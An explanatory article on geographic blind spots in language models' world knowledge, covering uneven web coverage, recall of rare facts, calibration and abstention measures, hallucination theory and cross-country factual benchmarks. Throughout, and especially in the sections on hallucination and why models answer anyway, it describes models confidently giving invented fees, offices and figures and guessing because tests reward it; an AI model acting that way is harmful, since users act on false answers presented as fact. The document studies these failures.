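# Geographic blind spots in language models' world knowledge and the reliability of AI agents

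## What a geographic blind spot is and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment of a word should come next. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and people ask them factual questions about every part of the world. A geographic blind spot is a place, or a group of places, about which a model is markedly less accurate than it is about others when answering the same kind of question. A fair comparison therefore asks the same question about different places. A model that can name the capital of France but not the opening hours of a land registry in rural Malawi may not have a blind spot, because it might not know the opening hours of a land registry in rural France either.

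Janowicz, Mai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Geography According to ChatGPT* that factual recall may vary by region because training text covers some regions less well than others. Web coverage, the amount and variety of online text about a place, matters more for some facts than for others. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, sort exam questions into four types. Region-agnostic questions, such as those about physical laws, have the same answer everywhere. Region-conditional questions, such as those about speed limits or professional licences, have answers that depend on the place. Region-anchored questions concern one region but have answers that reference works record worldwide, such as the date of a major historical event. Region-embedded questions concern facts that appear mostly in local-language or specialised sources, such as folk practices or minor local figures.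 An official fee is region-conditional, but in a small country it may also be as hard to find in English as a folk practice.

### Recall, retrieval and agents

Developers train a model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. At each step, the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the fragment of text that came next, then adjusts billions of numerical settings, called parameters, to make that fragment a little more likely. The model learns facts only through these adjustments. If hundreds of pages give the fee for registering a company in Ohio, the model becomes likely to complete a sentence about that fee with the right figure. *Recall from memory* means answering from what training left in the parameters, without looking anything up. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls this setting "parametric memory only".

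*Co-LMLM* (2026) describes the knowledge in a language model's parameters as stored implicitly. According to *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), this makes the knowledge expensive to update and its origin hard to trace. For example, a model may retain the old value of a fee that changed last spring, with no date attached. *The Future of Facts* (2026) adds that further training on a statement of the form "A is B" does not teach a model that B is A.

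In retrieval, software fetches documents, usually through a web search, and adds their text to the model's input before it answers. The answer then depends on whether a suitable page exists, whether the search finds it and whether the model reads it correctly. Thin web coverage of a place can therefore make answers less reliable both by giving the model little to learn from in training and by leaving few pages for the search to find.

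An *agent* is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as browsers, maps and forms, though the word has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's definition, which stresses accomplishing tasks independently, with Anthropic's, which stresses a model's control over its own processes and tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of commercial products, required four properties: autonomy, the pursuit of complex goals, direct interaction with an environment, and enough generality to handle loose instructions. Autonomy and direct interaction are easy to confuse. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) points out that tools determine which actions an agent can take, while its autonomy depends on how someone has configured it. For example, the same browser agent can be configured to submit a payment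 unprompted or to wait for a person to approve it.

In the *LoWAgent* test environment (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives a page's title and address, along with numbered lists of its links and forms. It then opens a page, follows a link, fills in and submits a form, or stops with an answer. After each action, the website changes and the agent receives the new page, until it stops or runs out of steps. A chatbot's mistake usually does harm only when a person acts on it, but Staufer and colleagues note that an agent can cause the harm directly.

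### An example: registering a workshop

Suppose a man who repairs motorcycles in a provincial town wants to register his workshop, and gives the job to an agent. His country is one about which the web holds little. The agent must find four things:

- the right office, which might be a municipal counter, a tax office or a registry in the provincial capital;
- the fee, which may depend on the size and type of business;
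- the payment method the office accepts, perhaps a bank deposit slip or mobile money and no cards;
- the current form, when older versions may still be in circulation online.

The case is invented, but the difficulty is common. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) observe in *Place Matters* that the laws governing the personal legal problems people bring to chatbots often vary down to the province or county, so an answer that is right for the country can be wrong for a particular town. The four items also depend on one another. The correct form does little good at the wrong office, and a fee paid by the wrong method may not count as paid.

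### Place, language and location

An agent's failure could be due to the place the question is about, the language of the question or the website, or the location of the user or of the machine that visits the website. The three coincide for the mechanic, who asks about his own town, in his own language, on a phone in that town. Research designs often fail to separate them too. Romanou and colleagues criticize many evaluations for using language as a stand-in for region. Exam questions collected in each country's own language change the place and the language together, while an American exam translated into thirty languages changes the language but its questions are still about America. Neither design alone can distinguish a model that reads Amharic badly from one that knows little about Ethiopia.

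Researchers can vary each of the three separately. To vary place, Curran and colleagues rewrote 100 requests for legal advice from Reddit, removing clues to their origin such as "DMV", the American name for a vehicle licensing office. They then used the same English scenario in each prompt and changed only the place, which was Los Angeles, London or Sydney.

To test the effect of language, Monjur and colleagues built six working websites, including a government services portal, and ran each in English, Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and Amharic. The code, database, tasks and services on offer were the same in every version. Prices appeared in local currencies at fixed exchange rates, so the versions differed in slightly more than language.

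Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of a user's location by adding a user profile naming one of 193 countries to requests with no geography in them, such as one for a metaphor about time. They also ran the requests with no profile, and with a profile whose location read "Unknown", to separate the effect of the country from the effect of having a profile at all. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, instead varied the user's stated country of origin, which may differ from the user's current location.

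For agents, the machine's location also matters, because websites show different content to visitors in different places. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the sports site ESPN, which shows or hides whole sports depending on where the visitor is. Visitors from the European Union may see consent banners that others don't. If the mechanic's agent runs on a rented server in another country, it may see a different version of the registry's site from the one on his phone, or may be unable to access the site.

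The language of a question does not settle which place it is about. "When does the tax year end?" has different answers in different English-speaking countries, and the same question in French could be about any of the 29 countries where French is an official language (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, *Location Not Found*, 2026). A model that answers without asking for the country must assume one, and the country whose rules it applies is its *default jurisdiction*. A model might know the correct fee for the mechanic's country and still give him the French one. *MAPLE* (2026) separates failures to recall a fact from failures to pick the right place. It tests recall with questions that name the place, and tests the model's choice of place with questions that leave it to the surrounding context.

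### Hallucination and confidence

A *hallucination* is a fluent, specific statement that is false or has no support. Curran and colleagues note that no definition is generally accepted, and usage varies in borderline cases. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a student who guesses at a hard exam question instead of admitting that he is unsure. The French fee given to the mechanic is a hallucination under the definition used here, because it is false for the place he asked about. The case is awkward, though, because the figure is real and would pass a check that the fee exists somewhere.

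Errors of this kind would matter less if the model signalled low confidence when it made them. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three signals of confidence: the probabilities the model assigns to the words it produces, the figure it states when asked, such as "80% sure", and whether it hedges or refuses to answer. These signals can disagree, and users and other software usually see only the text, so a study has to specify which signal it measured.

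*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of all the answers a calibrated model gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual summary of how far a model departs from this is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. The researcher sorts *N* answers into *M* groups, or bins, by confidence. For each bin *B*<sub>m</sub> she takes the gap between the share of right answers, acc, and the average confidence, conf, and then averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of all answers:

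$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Take ten invented answers about registration rules.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.24. Confidence exceeds accuracy in every row, so the model is overconfident. Real studies use far more answers, partly because the result depends on how the researcher groups answers into bins.

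A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores are useless. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every question. All its answers fall into one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.3, so the ECE is zero. But the mechanic can't use these scores to choose which of the agent's four findings to check, because all four have the same score.

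What such a model lacks is *discrimination*, the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

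$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(s^{+}>s^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^{+}=s^{-})$$

Here *s*<sup>+</sup> is the confidence of the right answer and *s*<sup>−</sup> that of the wrong one. The table has five right answers and five wrong ones, which makes 25 pairs. Each of the four right answers at 0.9 beats four wrong answers and ties with one, for 4.5 wins each and 18 in total. The right answer at 0.7 beats three, ties with one and loses to one, for 3.5 wins. The AUROC is therefore 21.5 / 25, or 0.86. For the model that always reports 30%, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level.

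Overconfidence is the easier of the two faults to repair. Changing the table's confidence values from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.7 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0 reduces the ECE on those ten answers to zero. The AUROC stays at 0.86 because the order of the answers does not change. Relabelling cannot raise the AUROC of the model that always reports 30%, because all its answers would still share the same confidence value.

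Averages over many countries can also hide a blind spot. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in each of 100 answers, and gets 76 of 80 right for a well-covered country and 14 of 20 right for a lightly covered one. It gets 90 of the 100 right overall, so its ECE is zero. Measured separately, its ECE is 0.05 for the first country, where it is underconfident, and 0.20 for the second, where it is overconfident.

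### Declining to answer

*Abstention* means declining to answer or act, or passing the matter to a person. Researchers commonly treat it as a rule that the model answers only when its confidence is above a cut-off. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) calls this framing selective prediction. The *answered share*, κ, is the fraction of questions the model answers (called "coverage" in the technical literature), and the *selective risk*, *r*(κ), is the error rate among those answers. In the table, answering everything gives κ = 1 and a risk of 50%. A cut-off at 0.7 leaves seven answers, two of them wrong, for a risk of 29%. At 0.9, the answered share is one half and the risk is 20%.

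Whoever deploys the model will usually start from the error rate they can tolerate, *r*<sub>0</sub>, and ask how much the model can do within it:

$$\kappa^{*}=\max\{\kappa : r(\kappa)\le r_0\}$$

If the limit is one error in five, κ* for the table is 0.5. Grimbly sets *r*<sub>0</sub> to a model's own error rate in English and calculates the share of questions the model can answer in another language at that rate. The same calculation would work between countries. It somewhat overstates the model's ability, because it chooses the cut-off using the correct answers, whereas a working system would have to fix the cut-off beforehand.

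An agent that abstains from answering can still help. If the mechanic has not named his country, the agent can ask him. If it is unsure of the fee, it can search for it or suggest that he call the office before he pays.

### Kinds of evidence

Theory and counts of training text can explain why errors should be concentrated in certain places, but they cannot establish that a particular model makes those errors. Factual tests across countries can do this by asking the same question about many places and scoring the answers against published figures. These tests are inexpensive and cover many countries, but a fact with a published figure for every country is seldom the kind a provincial clerk needs. Checks by lawyers come closer to the mechanic's problem but cover few places. Confidence measurements show whether low confidence could be used to make an agent stop, and retrieval experiments show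 whether documents can supply knowledge the model lacks.

Agents are tested on either mock or live websites, and Akkil and colleagues describe a weakness of each. Tests on mock websites can be repeated exactly, but the sites are simpler than real ones. Live websites are realistic but change between runs. Janowicz and colleagues write that studying a model's inner workings may explain why it does better for some regions, but cannot show how a deployed system affects people and places. Evidence of those effects comes from reports of real use, which record actual losses but rarely how many similar requests went well.

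## Why thin web coverage leads to confident errors

A model that has seen little text about a place more often answers questions about it in its usual tone than declines to answer. The common explanation has four steps: the web holds less text about some places than others, models recall rarely mentioned facts poorly, they answer regardless, and they fill in the details from places with more coverage. Researchers have measured the first two steps. The third rests partly on a theorem whose assumptions real training only partly meets, and the fourth is a conjecture with some supporting evidence.

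### How web text is spread across places

Many training sets draw on Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of roughly 250 billion web pages. *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus* (Ilyankou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 18.7% of its documents contain a street address or coordinates. The researchers sampled 39,900 documents from each of three releases between 2019 and 2024, used Gemini 1.5 Flash to find addresses and coordinates, and reviewed the results by hand. About 16.1% of the documents had an address and 7.0% had coordinates, with some overlap. Papers on geographic bias often repeat the 18.7% figure as the share of documents that can be located on a map, and *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models* (Decoupes and Guille, 2026) adds that the global coverage of these documents is highly uneven. The figure is not evidence of unevenness,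 because the 2024 study did not record which countries the addresses were in.

Counting pages that contain an address also doesn't measure how much of the web is about places. It leaves out a page on Malawian land law that has no address but includes a shop's page with an address in the footer. *Much of Geospatial Web Search Is Beyond Traditional GIS* (2026) cites an estimate that 56–59% of the information in the German Wikipedia relates to a place.

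Other counts give evidence of uneven coverage, but each is distorted in its own way. In Ilyankou and colleagues' sample, 1.5% of documents came from the Dutch web domain, and no African or South Asian country's domain passed 1%. But 45% came from .com, which anyone can use. *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora* (2020), which sorted Common Crawl pages by country domain, warns that such counts overrepresent countries like Estonia, whose sites use the national domain heavily, and underrepresent the United States.

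*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) instead used server locations to trace 175,000 pages from C4, an English training set filtered from Common Crawl. It found 51.3% of them on servers in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%, though each has tens of millions of English speakers. Many sites rent servers abroad, so the true gaps are probably smaller, but Nigeria's would have to shrink more than three-thousandfold to disappear. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports an audit of text, speech and video datasets in which South American material averaged less than 0.2%, with no sign of improvement.

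Wikipedia has an outsized influence for its size because developers tend to favour it as a trusted source. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of Wikipedia articles in each language with its number of speakers. Hausa, Igbo, Yorùbá and Nigerian Pidgin had between ten and a thousand times fewer articles than better-resourced languages with as many speakers, and the Pidgin edition has about 1,600. These counts measure coverage by language, and the English edition also covers Nigeria. *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models* (Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier work showing that Wikipedia and the volunteer map OpenStreetMap favour urban, affluent and English-speaking areas. The mechanic's provincial town may therefore be at a disadvantage both globally and within its own country.

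### Indirect signs of coverage

Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training text, so researchers look for traces of it in the models. Decoupes and colleagues examined the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the fragments a model reads. Its fixed vocabulary comes from strings that are frequent in a large body of text. If "London" has an entry of its own and "Ouagadougou" does not, the text probably mentioned London far more often. They looked up the English names of about 4,900 cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and recorded the share with an entry:

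| Model | North America | Europe | Africa | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 33.8% | 22.9% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| Multilingual BERT | 30.1% | 36.1% | 10.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3 | 1.4% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 1.0% |

The vocabulary of BERT, an older kind of model that fills in blanks, shows the expected skew. Checking the vocabulary for city names fails for models that write text, such as Llama 3, because their vocabularies consist mostly of short fragments. The few cities that appear tend to be spelled like ordinary words, such as Bath. Decoupes and colleagues acknowledge this, but know of no other way to estimate geographic coverage when the training text is secret. A model can also place a city correctly when the name is missing from its vocabulary. GPT-3.5 matched 81% of the African cities to the right country, though its vocabulary held only 1.2% of them.

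Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024), in *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, measured how well models predict the English people write in different places. They used perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to the words that actually come next. They collected tweets posted near 927 airports and kept topics comparable by building samples with one tweet for each of 250 common keywords. Six models from the OPT and BLOOM families generally predicted American and British English best and South and Southeast Asian English worst. For the largest OPT model, perplexity was 1.17 standard deviations below average in the United States and 1.06 above average in India.

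Both model families showed nearly the same pattern despite their different training sets. A country's population, its income per head and a city's international air traffic did not predict how well the models fitted local tweets. Nigeria is a counterexample to using server counts as a predictor. C4 held about a hundred times fewer pages from Nigerian servers than from Indian ones, yet the models fitted Nigerian tweets much better than Indian tweets. The fit also varied widely across Indian and Indonesian cities but hardly at all across British ones. Perplexity reflects unfamiliar slang and grammar as well as unfamiliar names, so a poor fit to tweets from Manila does not show that a model lacks facts about Manila.

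### From frequency to recall

Thin coverage matters because one mention of a fact is often not enough for a model to learn it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested how much repetition helps. For a trivia question such as where Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, the largest open model they tested, answered about 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when ten thousand did. The count is a rough measure of how often the training data stated a fact. In a sample of matching documents that the researchers read, a third held enough information to answer the question and another 27% held something relevant.

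Human annotators who could read the relevant text did best on questions about the rarest facts, the reverse of the models' pattern, which suggests that these questions aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also removed every document that matched a sample of questions, about 30% of the training set, and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell steeply on questions that had once had many matching documents but barely changed on those with few, most of which the original model had already got wrong. Removing the documents probably caused the drop, at least for a model of that size.

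*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2023) used Wikipedia page views to measure how popular a question's subject was. It also found that models were less accurate on less popular subjects, and that larger models improved mainly on popular ones. Collecting more web text may not help much either. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training sets and found that the order of facts by frequency was almost the same in each, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A place with little coverage in one training set therefore probably has little in the others.

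In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked how well the open model OLMo-7B recalled facts in twelve languages during training. The probability of correct recall rose with the logarithm of the number of documents mentioning a fact, with a correlation of 0.93. Going from 10 documents to 100 therefore helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, so a few dozen extra pages could matter a great deal for an obscure registry. Frequency is a weaker guide to whether the model will recall any single fact. In English, the best cut-off (108 documents) separated recalled facts from the rest with 82% accuracy, but the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so always predicting "recalled" would have been almost as accurate. The model still recalled some facts that were rare in other languages because English text repeated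 them, but this transfer was limited and mostly involved named entities.

Newer models have done better on rare facts that have a Wikipedia page than Kandpal and colleagues forecast. Their extrapolation suggested that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated facts a model has never stored from facts it has stored but cannot produce. They showed each model a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the fact. They counted the fact as stored if the model could usually supply the missing item, either by continuing the passage or by answering a question about it. They then asked about the same fact without the passage.

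GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts but still had difficulty recalling them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited. It could directly recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least-visited. Letting the model write out intermediate reasoning before answering narrowed that gap from about 21 percentage points to 12.5. When a model gets an obscure but encyclopedic fact wrong, it may therefore have failed to recall something it had stored, and more time to reason may help.

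Encyclopedias rarely list registry fees. Afolabi and colleagues put 100 questions on population and health statistics to eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, asking the same questions about Nigeria, Britain and the United States. In English, the models averaged 49–50% on the British and American figures and 20% on the Nigerian ones. No model exceeded 31% on Nigerian statistics in any language. Larger models have learned most of Wikipedia, but a country's administrative record may be largely missing from what they learn. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) had already found error rates 1.5 times higher for sub-Saharan African countries than for North American ones.

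### Why a model answers anyway

Poor recall alone doesn't explain why a model gives a false answer instead of no answer. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved that under certain conditions a model that has just been pretrained on text must produce falsehoods at a minimum rate, even if the text contains no errors. That minimum depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the text.

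The reasoning starts with an estimate that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 mentions of facts about a country, and 50 of them are the only mention of their fact. Hide each mention in turn and ask whether its fact appears among the other 999. For 50 of the 1,000, it does not. The chance that the next mention, drawn from the same kind of text, concerns a fact the model has never seen is therefore about

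$$\frac{N_1}{N}=\frac{50}{1000}=5\%$$

where *N* is the number of mentions and *N*<sub>1</sub> the number of facts mentioned once. For a second country with 300 one-time facts in 1,000 mentions, the estimate is 30%.

Now consider a model whose output matches the statistics of its training text. Real text about the second country spends about 30% of its factual statements on facts missing from the training set. To match it, the model must spend about 30% of its own factual statements on things it has not seen. It cannot tell the true ones from the false ones, and if the false possibilities greatly outnumber the true, almost everything it produces in that 30% will be false. In simplified form, the theorem is

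$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\frac{N_1}{N}-\text{miscalibration}-\text{small corrections}$$

Miscalibration here means the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real statistics of text, which is not the same quantity as the ECE. One of the corrections accounts for chance and shrinks as the number of mentions grows. It still exceeds 5% at 1,000 mentions, so the example illustrates the estimate but doesn't guarantee anything about the first country.

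The proof is sound, but it covers only what its assumptions describe:

- The facts must be arbitrary, meaning that nothing else in the text gives them away. A stranger's birthday qualifies. A registration fee qualifies only partly, because fees tend to be round numbers within a familiar range.
- There must be many false alternatives. If only two offices could handle a registration, a blind guess is right half the time.
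- The model's output must resemble its training text. Ordinary training pushes a model that way, but later tuning can undo it.
- The questions must resemble the text as well. Users who ask about minor offices that no page mentions will meet more errors than the estimate predicts.

Applying this theorem to geography also requires knowing what share of each country's facts appear only once in the training data, which Kandpal's and Liu's counts do not show. Thin coverage does not necessarily raise that share. If a country's few pages all repeat the same ten facts, its share would be low. The figures of 50 and 300 are invented, and the idea that real countries differ in this way remains a conjecture, though researchers could check it with an open training set.

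In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions and answers, including answers of "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays before it is tuned further. A model could avoid false statements by always saying "I don't know", but its output would then look nothing like its training text.

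Developers can in principle teach a model to abstain during post-training, the tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage it. Most of the tests they reviewed give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 10% chance of being right expects 0.1 points from a guess and zero from honesty, so it should always guess. They propose announcing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. The expected score of a guess with chance *p* of being right is then

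$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when *p* exceeds *t*. With *t* at 0.75, an error costs three points and a guess with a 30% chance of success loses 1.8 on average.

The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but the claim that it explains how deployed models behave is an argument about developers' incentives, and models have differed in how readily they guess. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) asked GPT-4 and Llama 2-70B about increasingly obscure subjects and found that both became less accurate. Llama's rate of false answers rose, as the incentive argument would suggest, while GPT-4's fell because it declined to answer more often. Training can therefore reduce the tendency to give false answers about obscure subjects.

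The false answer's confident tone has a separate cause, most likely that official pages and reference works state fees flatly, even for obscure offices, and a model that imitates them copies their tone along with their content.

### Where the false details come from

A language model's training data contains many sentences about registering a workshop in well-covered countries. In these sentences, the office is usually a ministry with "trade" or "commerce" in its name, and the fee is usually a modest round number. When the model completes "To register a workshop in…" for a country that rarely appears in the data, the few sentences about that country barely shift this pattern, so the model produces a plausible ministry and a typical fee. Training reinforces the pattern because governments resemble one another and it is often right. When it is wrong, a mechanic trying to register a workshop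 gets an office that sounds real and a fee he has no reason to doubt.

Stillman and Kruspe (2025), in *Biased Geolocation in LLMs*, found similar behaviour in a much simpler task. They gave four small and mid-sized open models the coordinates of 20 random points in each of 177 countries and asked which country each point was in. The instructions allowed "not available" as an answer, but less than 2% of each model's answers were missing or unusable. The best of the four, Llama 3-8B, correctly identified an average of 13.3 of the 20 points per European country and 3.3 per African country. It usually had the right continent for African points, naming an African country for 15.7 of every 20. Its most frequent answers were South Africa and Mozambique. Llama 3-70B tended to name countries with larger economies (a correlation of 0.54 with GDP), but this link was weak in the other three models.

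These guesses fit the idea that models fill gaps with information from better-known places, but coordinates are an odd test of it, since few texts pair random coordinates with a country name. A direct test would be to trace an invented fee to its source, perhaps with a retraining experiment like Kandpal's that removes the French registry pages and checks whether the mechanic's wrong answer changes.

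### Rival explanations

A gap between countries could have causes other than the amount of text about them, most obviously language. To isolate the effect of language, *NaijaFacts* asked every question in English, Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered scores by 9 points on Nigerian facts and by 22 to 24 points on British and American facts, where models had scored higher in English. Letting models answer Yorùbá questions in English recovered only 1.9 points, so difficulty composing a Yorùbá answer accounts for little of the loss. But language cannot explain the 30-point gap between countries when every question is in English.

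Afolabi and colleagues also argue that online prominence is not the cause, because the models scored about the same on the United States and Britain even though the United States is far more prominent online. This argument is weak because recall rises with the logarithm of frequency and cannot pass 100%, so two heavily covered countries could score alike while a thinly covered one lags far behind. Where a model was built mattered little, as American models were not consistently better on American facts than on British ones.

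Outdated knowledge may explain part of the Nigerian gap. Afolabi and colleagues reject this explanation because the models scored about as poorly on questions about Nigeria's 2006 census (9.2%) as on those about a 2024 health survey (8.6%). But only three of the 100 questions concern the census, while 81 come from the survey, whose final report appeared in 2025. Some of the models may have finished training before much text about the survey existed. A set of questions spread evenly over the past twenty years would show how much of the gap reflects the age of the facts.

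Post-training might erase knowledge as well as encourage guessing. Decoupes and Guille asked open models for the coordinates of the 1,000 largest French municipalities. Among the larger models, those tuned to follow instructions generally did worse than their untuned versions. Tuning may have erased some geographic knowledge or only made it harder to retrieve. This effect could explain a gap between countries only if it were greater for countries with little web coverage, which the experiment could not test because it covered only France.

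The format of official data may matter more than whether the data exists. When Afolabi and colleagues extended their questions to all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 96% of those on culture and 98% of those on politics, but only 26% of those on statistics. They conjecture that this is because the figures sit in tables inside PDF reports, while training text is mostly prose. That cannot be the full explanation, since American and British agencies publish tables too. Journalists and encyclopedias probably repeat American and British figures in prose more often, so the problem would again be thin coverage.

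Their test also left out questions for which no figure was available, though real users ask those too. If the mechanic's registry has never published its fee, adding more training text won't help, and the right response is to give the user the registry's phone number.

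## Factual tests that ask the same question about different places

The World Bank publishes the same statistics for nearly every country, so researchers can use them to compare how accurately models answer questions about each one. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) built *WorldBench* from 11 of these statistics, including population, unemployment, carbon dioxide emissions per head and the share of parliamentary seats held by women. Each statistic had figures for about 200 countries, which made 2,225 questions. The researchers put every question to 20 models released in 2023, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2. Later studies of news events, time zones and travel advice all cite the test.

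### National statistics

Each prompt told the model to reply with a number only, gave a worked example about Switzerland, and then asked for one statistic for one country. If the model answers *a* and the World Bank's figure is *b*, the error is

$$\text{error}=\frac{|a-b|}{\max(a,b)}$$

Suppose a country has 20 million people. The error is the difference between the model's answer and the true figure, divided by the larger of the two. An answer of 16 million has an error of 4/20, or 0.2, and an answer of 25 million has an error of 5/25, which is also 0.2. An answer ten times too high or too low scores 0.9. No answer can score more than 1, so one very wrong answer cannot dominate an average.

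The mean error was 0.316 for North America, 0.321 for Europe and Central Asia, and 0.461 for sub-Saharan Africa, about 1.5 times the North American figure. Errors also rose steadily as income fell, from 0.346 for high-income countries to 0.480 for low-income ones. The 15 countries with the smallest errors were all high-income, and the 15 with the largest were all low-income. Every model had a gap of at least 0.1 between its best and worst regions. When Moayeri and colleagues sorted the countries into random groups, the gaps were much smaller for nearly every model, so chance is unlikely to explain the regional differences.

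The gap between North America and sub-Saharan Africa is wider in median error than in mean error. In a run without GPT-4, the median error was 0.19 for North America and 0.46 for sub-Saharan Africa, or 2.4 times as large. The World Bank groups Bermuda with the United States and Canada as "North America", and the models' large errors on Bermuda raised the region's mean.

The researchers dropped the 11.1% of answers from which their software could not extract a number. They read a sample of these and found that in 85% of them the model had declined to answer or written gibberish. If models declined more often on poor countries, the published averages leave out many of the questions the models were least able to answer, and the scores understate the gap in knowledge. The averages also give no credit for declining to answer when a model lacks the knowledge.

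The example in the prompt also affected the errors. When the researchers replaced Switzerland with Mali, the mean error of the 15 open models fell from 0.515 to 0.466 for sub-Saharan Africa and rose from 0.346 to 0.379 for North America. This cut the gap between the two regions roughly in half, from 0.169 to 0.087, though Moayeri and colleagues call the reduction in disparity slight. The gap in medians shrank by a third. Models that are unsure of a figure probably guess close to the one in the prompt, and a Malian figure is usually a better guess for Niger than a Swiss one. If so, the size of the African error depends partly on what models base their guesses on, which fits the conjecture that they fill gaps with details from better-known places.

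Some models added a source despite the instruction to give only a number. They mentioned the World Bank, whose figures were the answer key, in 650 answers, and the mean error on those answers was 0.465. Answers with a citation were no more accurate than answers without one, so, at least for models of that generation, naming a ministry as the source of a registration fee was no reason to trust the figure more.

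### News events

*TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tests language models' recall of events. Wikipedia keeps a page for each year in many countries, listing notable events with links to news reports. From those reports, the model DeepSeek-V3 wrote over 23,000 question-and-answer pairs on 22 countries and a worldwide category, covering 2015 to April 2025. For countries where English is not the main language, each question exists in English and in a local language. DeepSeek-V3 also graded the answers, and it agreed with a human grader on 88.5% of a sample of 200.

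Accuracy for 12 of the 22 countries was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States. The largest gap was 41 points, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo was among the countries with the lowest accuracy. Some of these gaps could reflect when each model finished training, so the researchers repeated the comparison with events before 2023, which could have appeared in all nine models' training data. Accuracy for nine countries was still at least 20 points lower than for the United States, and the largest gap was 40.

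These questions are similar in kind, but they differ from country to country. The United Kingdom has 4,242 English questions and the Congo 144. The British list is so long that it must include many events beyond the year's biggest stories, while the Congolese list probably includes few others. The British questions may therefore be harder on average, in which case the real gap is larger than the measured one. Many other African countries have so few events listed on Wikipedia that a test built this way can't include them.

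Almeida and colleagues compared accuracy on the pre-2023 events with four national indicators. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 when two lists put the countries in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Language of the questions | GDP | Human Development Index | Average years of schooling | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Each country's own language | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.02 |

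The paper's summary reports correlations above 0.7 with indicators such as human development. This holds for questions in local languages, but in English only GDP reaches 0.7, so much of the apparent link with development and schooling seems to come from language. Translation changed accuracy by less than 3 points for 10 of the 16 countries where the researchers tried it, but accuracy fell sharply in Amharic (Ethiopia) and Tok Pisin (Papua New Guinea). Those two countries also have the fewest years of schooling in the sample, so their drops in accuracy would strengthen the correlation with schooling.

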